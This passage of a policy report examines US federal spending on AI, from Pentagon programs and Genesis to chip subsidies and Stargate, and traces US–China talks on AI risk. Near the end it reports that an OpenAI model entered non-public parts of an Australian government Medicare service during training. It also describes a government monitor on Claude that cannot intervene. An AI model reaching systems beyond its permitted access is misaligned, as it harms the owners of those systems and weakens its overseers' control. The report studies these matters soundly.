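The Pentagon's $58.5 billion request for AI includes $46.0 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in protected data centers, extra commercial capacity for peaks in demand, and portable computing units for field use. The plan includes a central training facility, so the military could develop AI models as well as buy them. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gave a lower figure for supercomputers and their infrastructure, which probably covers one part of the same plan.

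Of the remaining AI money, $6.8 billion is for building AI into military and business systems, $2.3 billion for the Maven targeting and command software and a related network, and $2.2 billion for research.

All of the $46.0 billion, and $39.2 billion of the $54.0 billion for autonomous systems, would come from the second reconciliation law. Without it, the $112.5 billion request would fall to about $27.3 billion. The Pentagon described both large sums as multi-year investments, so they are not yearly rates of spending, even if Congress provides them in full.

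The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which absorbed a Biden-era program to acquire thousands of cheap drones, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, an increase of 24,070%. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the request is in the base budget. If Congress provided only that amount, the increase would be about 340%.

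The other $53.6 billion is for the Drone Dominance program. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it into $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defenses against enemy drones, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and support. Collaborative autonomy is software that lets machines work together on a commander's general instructions. It is only 8% of the program but the part most relevant to loss of control, because it reduces how often a person has to direct each machine.

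### Four agreements and their ceilings

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military and administrative work. The Pentagon had announced OpenAI's award a month earlier. The total reaches $800 million only if the office exercises every option (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, 2025).

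The contract database HigherGov shows how little of that the Pentagon had committed. It obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of the award, and the records for Anthropic and Google show the same amount. The fourth record names a company called AIQ Phase LLC, almost certainly xAI, and has the same award value. The comparison is:

- Ceilings: 4 × $200 million = $800 million
- Recorded awards: 4 × about $2 million = about $8 million
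- Share of the ceilings: $8 million ÷ $800 million = 1%

Actual payments could be lower still, but the Anthropic and Google records date from August 2025, so they would not show later increases. OpenAI's record is more recent. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and raised its recorded value by one dollar.

The public records probably miss some of the money. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and OpenAI amended their contract on February 27, 2026, to let company engineers work alongside military users. A month later, OpenAI's public record showed no matching increase. The Pentagon may be paying for that work through a different agreement or a classified one. US Cyber Command has its own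 $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI.

Spending is a poor measure of how much the military uses these models. In August 2025, the General Services Administration announced a deal offering Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). At that price, a model can become part of government work while adding little to recorded spending.

### What the agreements include on risk

The four agreements also call for some work that could count as caution. The companies were to run "risk forecasting" exercises to help the Pentagon anticipate dangers from coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that having companies report on the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. Her objection is strong if the Pentagon relies on these forecasts alone, although developers know things about their unreleased models that an outside evaluator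 would struggle to find out. OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns loss of control.

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over limits on the use of Claude under their agreement. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, and on August 27, 2026, a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier, so it may never spend the rest of the agreement's $200 million.

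The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little a supplier can do once the military has its model. The government version of Claude has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic can neither see the scores nor enforce its usage limits by technical means. If such a model began acting against its operators' intentions on a military network, the Pentagon would have to notice and stop it without the developer's help.

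### Maven

Maven Smart System is software from the data company Palantir that commanders use to direct operations. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million.

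By June 2026 the government had obligated $328.9 million under this contract, HigherGov reported:

- Ceiling: $480 million + $795 million = $1,275 million
- Share obligated: $328.9 million ÷ $1,275 million = about 26%
- Share of the contract period that had passed: about 2 years ÷ 5 years = 40%

Spending was therefore behind an even pace, but DefenseScoop (2025) reported that officials had raised the ceiling to prepare for demand they expected over the following four years. The military has committed a much larger share of Maven's ceiling than of the four frontier agreements' ceilings, probably because it was already using Maven when it signed.

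The main contract does not cover all Maven spending. Palantir also received a five-year, $99.8 million contract to extend access to all the military branches, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024), and in January 2026 the Army placed a $3.2 million order under another contract. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, according to a DefenseScoop report summarized in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. That is more than the main contract's five-year ceiling, so Maven is one program where actual spending could soon exceed the announced figures.

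### Testing and the study of advanced AI

The Pentagon has not given a clear figure for the cost of testing whether its AI systems behave reliably. In its 2027 overview, it promised to evaluate AI tools "in real time" and to test new autonomous systems, but gave no figure for either. It said the aim was to deliver systems faster and drop models that perform badly. Those tests could catch an unreliable model, but a model that performs well can still evade its operators, and detecting that ability requires different tests.

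Some development programs also fund testing. The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, for instance, covers both, and the Pentagon did not separate the amounts. The sums that can be tied to reliability or control are much smaller, such as the $3.9 million SABER contract and the awards DARPA plans under AI Forge.

Congress has given the Pentagon one duty that comes closer to addressing loss of control. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 directs the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study AI more advanced than current systems, including artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The committee is also to develop policy on adopting such AI and reducing its risks, so the duty is both a caution measure and a step toward wider military use. Because the act is an authorization,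 it provides no money for this work.

### Intelligence agencies

Nobody outside the government can tell how much the intelligence agencies spend on AI, because the government publishes yearly totals for national and military intelligence without breaking them down by program. Intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the court.

Adding an estimate for the intelligence agencies would risk counting money twice, because much of their budget is part of the defense budget and the Pentagon intends the AI Arsenal to serve them too. The Pentagon's own figures also have gaps. It requested $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" in 2027 but kept the details classified.

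### A narrow and a broad total

The narrow total covers frontier and general-purpose AI: the AI Arsenal, the money for building AI into the Pentagon's systems, and research. It leaves out Maven, a specialized military product. The broad total covers all AI and autonomous systems, including Maven and drones, but not defenses against drones.

| | Narrow total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 request | $55.0 billion | $112.5 billion |
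| Part that needs a second reconciliation law | $46.0 billion | $85.2 billion |
| Part in the regular budget | Up to $9.0 billion | Up to $27.3 billion |

The last row is a maximum because the Pentagon requested another $2.9 billion in reconciliation money for AI, including the classified $2.4 billion, and may have counted it in these totals.

The narrow total fits the definition of acceleration spending better, because the broad total includes remotely piloted aircraft, which do little to make AI more capable. The narrow total still overstates the money for frontier models, because the Pentagon's new computers would run other kinds of AI too. Both totals are requests, and far less money has been committed. Public records list about $11.5 million for the four frontier companies, including the Cyber Command agreement. The closest equivalent for the broad total is the $7.2 billion that all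 federal agencies had obligated on AI contracts by March 2026.

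## Federal support for AI infrastructure and science

Outside the Pentagon, the federal government supports AI mainly by helping companies and scientists spend on it. Agencies pay for some research and chip factories directly. The government also lends money to power companies, gives tax breaks on equipment, and offers land and faster permits for data centers. The $5 billion that the White House announced for AI-driven science in July 2026 appears to be mostly money that agencies already had or expected to get. The much better-known $500 billion for the Stargate data centers is private money.

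| Kind of support | Main item | Headline amount | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriated money | Grants for chip factories, 2022 | $39 billion | Up to the full amount, less anything recovered from shares in Intel |
| Appropriated money | Genesis Mission, July 2026 | More than $5 billion over several years | Up to the full amount, but little of it looks additional |
| Loans and guarantees | Chip loans under the 2022 law | Up to $75 billion | Up to $6 billion, taken from the $39 billion |
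| Loans and guarantees | Energy Department loan to restart a reactor, 2025 | $1 billion | The expected loss, which would be $50 million at 5% |
| Tax relief | Credit for chip factories | No limit | $24 billion over ten years, by a 2022 estimate at a lower rate |
| Tax relief | Immediate write-off of equipment, 2025 | No limit | About $363 billion over ten years, across all industries |
| Permission | Federal land and faster permits | None | Close to zero |

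### What the $5 billion consists of

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. He directed the Energy Department to build a platform connecting federal supercomputers, laboratories, scientific data and AI systems. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Scientists apply AI to a list of designated problems, from nuclear power to childhood cancer. The list had grown from 26 to 33 by November 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Most of this work spreads the use of AI in science and does little to make the leading general-purpose models more capable. An exception is a project to design more efficient chips for AI computing.

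The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) does not divide the total by agency or year. Several agencies gave figures of their own:

| Agency | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Over $1.5 billion | Over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Over $1.2 billion | Fiscal 2026 and 2027 |
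| NSF | $583 million | $400 million of it over four years |
| Energy Department | Over $250 million | Three years for the largest award |
| NASA | Over $100 million | "The next few years" |

These five agencies' amounts add up to about $3.6 billion. If the White House counted all of them, the remaining $1.4 billion or so would have to come from other agencies or from spending that the five did not itemize. The Pentagon's share probably overlaps with its own AI budget, so adding the two would count some money twice.

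Reports disagreed about how much money the Energy Department's first 278 projects receive. Skinner (2026), writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, described them as sharing up to $5 billion. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), put the department's contribution at just over $250 million. The newsletter's figure is more plausible. AIP described the largest award, $60 million over three years for AI in nuclear energy, as about one-fifth of the funding for all 278 projects. That implies a total of roughly $300 million, or 6% of $5 billion.

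The White House grouped three problems on its July list under protecting the nation from emerging threats: detecting biological threats, making materials for nuclear weapons and tracing nuclear material to its source. None of the three concerns AI systems that escape human control, even though another problem on the list calls for "self-driving" laboratories. The NSF's $400 million will pay for 20 laboratories that AI can program. That is about $100 million a year, several times what the AI Forge program is likely to award for research on understanding, controlling and protecting AI.

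### How much of the money is new

Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the House science committee that the $5 billion would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, Kovac reported. The NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* describes its $1.2 billion as "obligated FY26 and planned FY27 funding aligned to these challenge areas", so the total includes some grants the NIH had already made.

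Much of the Energy Department's share also came from existing budgets. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress, traced most of the early funding to the department's regular appropriations and to money its laboratories set aside for their own research. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood likewise concluded that the department's $293 million call for proposals in March 2026 was not new investment. The clearest new money came from the 2025 reconciliation law, which provided $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and $115 million for AI at the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. The two amounts together equal about 5% of the $5 billion.

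In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. A Genesis grant for materials research that a laboratory would have done anyway takes nothing from other science, but funding an AI project instead of a climate project from the same account leaves climate scientists with less money, even though the department's total spending is unchanged.

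Some of the $5 billion also depended on budgets that Congress had not passed. The Pentagon's $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027 is about a quarter of the total. Over two to four years, the total comes to between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion a year. Stan put annual federal research spending at roughly $200 billion, so Genesis would be about 1% of that.

Congress has been less supportive of the Genesis Mission than the White House has. The administration requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the Energy Department, partly to run three supercomputers. It wanted to take the money from funds that Congress had already appropriated for hydrogen projects under President Biden, according to Zhang (2026) in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. Both chambers rejected the request, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes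 need for more funding*. A Senate committee's draft bill would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for related work across three of the department's offices. House appropriators supported the mission but asked for more detail on its costs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

Gil told Wilkinson that funding was limiting the mission. By November 2026 companies and other partners had promised $2.5 billion, up from the $800 million announced in July. They are contributing mainly computing power, access to models and similar help rather than cash. Google's share is $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Companies can value such gifts well above what they cost to provide, so the $2.5 billion does not belong in a federal total. Separately, the Energy Department announced $159 million in further project awards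 in October and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

### Genesis beside the proposed research cuts

The administration promised the $5 billion for Genesis over several years while asking Congress to cut at least $10.9 billion from other research in fiscal 2027 alone. Its request would take $4.8 billion from the NSF and $1.1 billion from the Energy Department's Office of Science, the main federal sponsor of basic physics research. It would also take at least $5 billion from the NIH, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* (2026).

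The cuts would also affect AI, but funding for computing research at the Office of Science would fall by only 1%, compared with 54% for biological and environmental research. Earth system modeling would lose 76% of its funding, and the remainder would focus on "harnessing AI" and work with Genesis.

Congress is unlikely to accept cuts of that size. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $3.9 billion for the NSF, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, $125 million more than in 2026. If that pattern holds, Genesis will redirect money within a roughly flat science budget.

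Agencies can also reduce research spending without a vote. Asked in July about nearly $1 billion in grants that NSF had held up, Kratsios told the committee that he did not know the details. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* quoted an AI researcher at the University of North Carolina whose department had limited recruitment to three graduate researchers because it lacked money. That limit began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his cuts cannot be the original cause.

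### Grants for chip factories

Congress made its largest appropriation connected to AI hardware before the current boom, in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The act provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion to help companies build and expand factories in the United States. The Biden administration awarded up to $7.9 billion to Intel and up to $6.6 billion to the American subsidiary of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced AI chips.

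Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, mainly because it feared losing access to chips from Asia. The factories the law subsidizes also supply phones, cars and weapons, so only part of the $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies counts as spending to speed up AI, and there is no official estimate of that part. But American AI companies depend on a small number of advanced factories, and subsidies that move some of this production out of Taiwan protect the whole industry's supply.

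In August 2025 the Trump administration changed the terms of the largest award under the CHIPS and Science Act, which had gone to Intel. It used $8.9 billion in funding for the company, most of it unpaid grants under the act, to buy a stake of about 10%. The government may eventually sell the shares for more or less than it spent, whereas it would not have recovered the grants.

The same law appropriated money for chip companies but set a funding target for the NSF that later Congresses did not have to meet. It authorized $18.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2027, according to the House Science Committee, but the administration requested only $4.0 billion.

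### How the budget counts a loan

In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to restart a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the power for 20 years to match its data centers' electricity use.

Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the budget shows only the loan's expected lifetime cost, which depends on the interest rate and the chance of default. Suppose a borrower pays the same interest rate that the Treasury pays on its own debt, and officials see a 10% chance of a default in which the government would lose half the loan. These are illustrative figures, not the department's estimate for Constellation:

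- Expected loss: 10% × 50% = 5%
- Cost in the budget: 5% × $1 billion = $50 million
- Money the borrower receives: $1 billion

If the borrower defaulted, the government would lose $500 million, ten times the recorded cost. If the borrower paid a somewhat higher interest rate, the extra interest could cover the expected loss, and the budget would show no cost. Agencies revise their cost estimates each year, and under a standing law the government pays for any increase without a new vote in Congress.

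A loan can therefore look like a $1 billion subsidy or a $50 million one, but neither figure includes what the borrower saves because a commercial lender would charge more for the same risk. The Congressional Budget Office publishes alternative "fair-value" estimates that include the price of risk, and they usually show a higher cost.

This method lets a small appropriation support much more lending. In the 2022 chip law, Congress allowed the Commerce Department to use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion to cover the cost of up to $75 billion in loans and guarantees, which implies an expected cost of 8%. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Energy Department $1 billion for an energy lending program. At an expected cost of 5%, that would support $20 billion in loans, although many of the projects would serve homes and factories as well as data centers.

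The department also guarantees private bank loans, including $1.6 billion in October 2025 for the utility AEP to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. Data centers are only one reason demand on those lines is growing, so counting either all or none of the guarantee as support for AI would be misleading.

### Tax relief

Companies that build chip factories can also claim a tax credit. Congress set the credit at 25% of eligible investment in 2022 and raised it to 35% in the 2025 reconciliation law, for facilities that enter service after 2025. On a $10 billion investment, the increase is worth another $1 billion. To qualify, companies must start construction by the end of 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2022, before the increase, that the credit would cost $24 billion over ten years, but the law doesn't cap the total.

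Data center owners benefit more from another provision of the 2025 law, which lets businesses deduct the full price of new equipment in the year they start using it. The ordinary schedule spreads the deduction for servers over six tax years. At the 21% corporate rate, a company that buys $1 billion in servers can reduce its first-year tax bill by $210 million, compared with $42 million under the ordinary schedule. The company would eventually save the full $210 million either way, so it gains only by getting the money sooner, which is worth about $17 million at 5% interest.

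The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, put the immediate deduction at about $363 billion through 2034. That figure covers every industry and does not show AI's share. The deduction could still be among the largest federal supports for AI, because few industries are buying as much equipment. This support also grows automatically with the industry's spending, whereas Congress has to renew appropriations.

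### Federal land and faster permits

The Biden and Trump administrations both offered federal land for data centers, on different terms. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments each to identify at least three sites that private companies could lease. The companies would pay for construction and supply clean power. Biden also set conditions on security and on evaluating the national security risks of AI models developed at the sites, so the order was a precaution as well as a way to speed up construction.

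Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318. He told agencies to find suitable land and to speed up environmental reviews for large projects, including those with at least $500 million in committed investment. He also told them to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a full environmental review. A company could therefore accept a large federal loan without slowing its project down. The new order has no condition on evaluating models.

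A day later the Energy Department named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All have a nuclear history and offer secure land, often with power lines nearby. In July 2026, the department's nuclear weapons agency selected the contractor Amentum for an AI data center and energy project at Savannah River, according to a headline listed by AIP. Leasing the land costs the government little and may bring in rent.

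### Stargate and the private money

Trump stood beside the leaders of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House in January 2025 as they announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centers (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever*). The money was to come from the companies and their investors, although the setting made Stargate look like a federal program.

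The plan has since split into separate deals. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, citing The Information, reported that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers more than a year after the announcement. Yet construction was going ahead under the Stargate name. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, found activity at all seven American sites in April 2026 (*OpenAI Stargate*, 2026). The site in Abilene, Texas, was already running at about 0.6 gigawatts, and Epoch AI projected more than 9 gigawatts in total by 2029. Ownership varies by site. For example, SoftBank owns the chips at the Milam site in Texas, while Oracle owns those in New Mexico.

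The Milam site gives a rough idea of how much of the $500 billion is real. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) estimates its capital cost at $32.5 billion for 857 megawatts. At the same cost per gigawatt:

- All projected sites: 9 gigawatts × $37.9 billion = about $341 billion
- Abilene in April 2026: 0.6 gigawatts × $37.9 billion = about $23 billion

Costs vary by chip and site, so these figures could be well off. They suggest that companies had built a small part of the plan by spring 2026 but had projects under way that could cost most of the headline sum. Even the part running in April would have cost several times the $5 billion for Genesis.

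Private companies also offer guarantees similar to federal loan guarantees. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus at a former uranium processing plant in Ohio, where SoftBank's energy subsidiary plans a $33 billion power plant. Nvidia is backing part of the project's credit and has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion in losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and the owner has to sell (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). That maximum is more than Congress allowed for all loans and guarantees under the chip law.

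### Whether permission matters more than money

Because private spending is so large, defenders of the administration's approach can argue that federal dollars are the wrong measure of its support. On this view, permits and policy allow private spending to go ahead, so an order that costs nothing can matter more than a large grant.

The value of a faster permit can be estimated. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a campus that sits idle for six months while the company waits for approval to run its power plant. If its cost of capital is 8% a year, the delay costs it $400 million, not counting lost sales. An official who removes that delay gives the company a benefit worth $400 million that does not appear in the federal budget.

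On November 19, 2026, Texas regulators permitted 2,582 megawatts of gas engines for a Stargate campus in Shackelford County. An earlier permit had covered only 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs, according to Thomas (2026) in Cleanview, a newsletter that tracks data centers. Regulators had just resumed approvals after a two-month pause, and they permitted about 5 gigawatts of such plants within days. Companies could not have legally run that equipment without the permits.

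But construction on the campus was well under way by October, during the pause. The developers had committed money before getting permission for all the power they needed, so permits may affect when a campus opens more than whether it gets built. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* also reported nearly $90 billion in data center construction under way in Texas after the state stopped approvals.

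The Texas permits also came from a state, which weakens the case for counting federal orders as decisive support. Trump can open federal land and shorten federal reviews, but he cannot issue a Texas air permit. He has told reporters that communities would oppose data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", TechSpot reported. Gina Hinojosa, the state's governor-elect, campaigned on pausing all data center permits until new guardrails were in place.

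## US–China talks on AI risk

Talks with China, like federal permits, involve little federal spending. Under President Biden, American and Chinese officials met once to discuss AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024. The dialogue then lapsed for more than two years, until the Trump administration revived it in September 2026 and the two governments agreed to alert each other to AI incidents. By late November, neither government had explained who would receive an alert or what would justify one. Neither had announced that the next exchange, due that month, had taken place.

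### One meeting in Geneva

On November 15, 2023, in Woodside, California, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to hold the first dialogue. Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two weeks earlier. The White House said the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through government talks. They set no date, and officials took six months to arrange a session.

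The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Two technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science ministry, the state planning agency and other bodies. He was a diplomat who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania and handled the whole relationship with the United States, not only technology.

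The two sides also wanted to discuss different things. American officials told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls and did not expect a joint result. In the meeting, they explained the American approach to AI safety and complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation protested American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

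The US and Chinese governments each published a short account of the talks, and neither account dealt with AI systems escaping human control. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi produced the only agreed text of this period when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment.

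The United States had already adopted this position in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and Britain and France had made similar commitments. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. In September China declined to endorse a nonbinding document on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul. Its agreement in Lima two months later was therefore a change in its public position.

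The commitment covers only the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. AI could still produce the warning that a president acts on, or draw up the options he chooses from. Neither country can check the other's compliance, because it cannot see how much of the other's launch order came from software. There is also little sign that either had planned to let AI make the decision. Still, the commitment is the only text in which both governments have agreed that AI should not have a particular power, so it bears more directly on loss of control than anything that came out of the Geneva talks.

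### Why there was no second round

Biden may have run out of time to hold a second session, though that would explain only the first eight months of a 28-month break in the talks. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August 2024, and China's account of the visit mentioned holding a second round at an appropriate time. Biden's party lost the election in November, and he left office in January 2025. The first session had taken six months to arrange, so an eight-month gap was not unusually long.

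Another explanation is that the talks were never going to work, because Beijing wanted relief from chip controls that Washington refused to discuss. The United States tightened those controls again in December 2024 and January 2025. China had also shown that it would break off talks over an unrelated grievance when it suspended nuclear arms control discussions in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. But it did not suspend the AI dialogue, and a month later it was still discussing a second round.

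Events in 2026 also count against this explanation, because China came to the new talks although the chip dispute had not eased. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, noted that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept export controls off the agenda. China also came even though American agencies had accused six Chinese companies on September 8 of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' output.

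The change of administration explains most of the delay. Trump dropped Biden's approach to AI and spent much of 2025 in a trade war with China. Talks on AI resumed once both leaders wanted them, while the chip controls were still in place. However, either government could have caused the lapse alone, and the public record does not show how hard each tried to arrange a meeting in 2025.

### The return through the trade talks

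AI returned to the US–China agenda when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) said the visit had moved AI into a more practical framework for dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. By July 21, Reuters had reported a planned AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026).

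The talks took place in New York on September 20, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Huxiu reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Greer spent eight hours with Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. China's commerce ministry later called the talks the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

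Bessent wanted a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, listed runaway AI agents among the main risks on which the two sides hoped to reach a common understanding. Loss of control had therefore become an explicit subject of the talks, which it had not been in the published accounts of Geneva. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier.

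Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published the agreement on AI late on the last evening. Hours earlier, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy nonprofit, had written that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

Commentators have offered several reasons for the revival. Huxiu attributes it to a near miss at sea. On September 18 CNN reported that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship as carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware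 of the matter.

Huxiu linked the incident to the agreement based on their timing. CNN's story appeared on September 18, talks began on September 20, and China published the agreement on September 26. But Reuters had reported the planned dialogue two months before CNN's story, so the story cannot have prompted it. The incident itself might have, if officials on both sides already knew of it, though neither government has linked the two. The incident was also an ordinary fault rather than a loss of control, since the chatbot gave a wrong answer and people could overrule it.

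Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. This explanation suits Beijing, so it carries little weight alone, but some American reporting partly supports it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, interpreted the pact as an acknowledgment that China was serious competition.

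Holding the AI dialogue inside the trade talks has an advantage over the Geneva arrangement because Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents and already meet regularly. Diplomats do not have to find a reason to convene. But it also ties the dialogue to tariffs. In September the two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, and if the truce collapses, the AI talks could end too. Neither Bessent nor He is an AI specialist, and the published agreement does not give the Center a role.

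### Two texts of one agreement

Each government published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of both, and the full Chinese version is in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
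| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The US and Chinese accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's own text does not confirm this, and two months later the Chinese state news agency was still using "artificial intelligence" for Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" for Trump's.

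Trump has ordered a legal definition of "super intelligence" (SI). If the definition Washington adopts covers only very advanced systems, Washington might not regard a failure in an ordinary model as an SI incident, though Beijing would regard it as an AI incident.

After the summit, the governments also described the dialogue's purpose differently. Bessent said in a November 10 speech that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's published summary includes neither.

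At a foreign ministry briefing on September 28, a reporter suggested to the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, that the agreement reflected American thinking more than Chinese, because Washington preferred a limited arrangement covering safety and warnings while Beijing had long wanted broad rules negotiated among many countries. Guo replied that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to talk with Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva, but this time it also accepted a bilateral warning system.

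### What the alert channel still lacks

Reporters have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but in September the two governments agreed only to create it. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes noted on November 17, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Huxiu added that Beijing had not named an office to answer, and that the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious.

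A real incident shows how much depends on these details. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics that were not open to the public. The company found no evidence that the model had reached the records of individual patients. Suppose the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry. For the channel to help, several things would have to happen in order:

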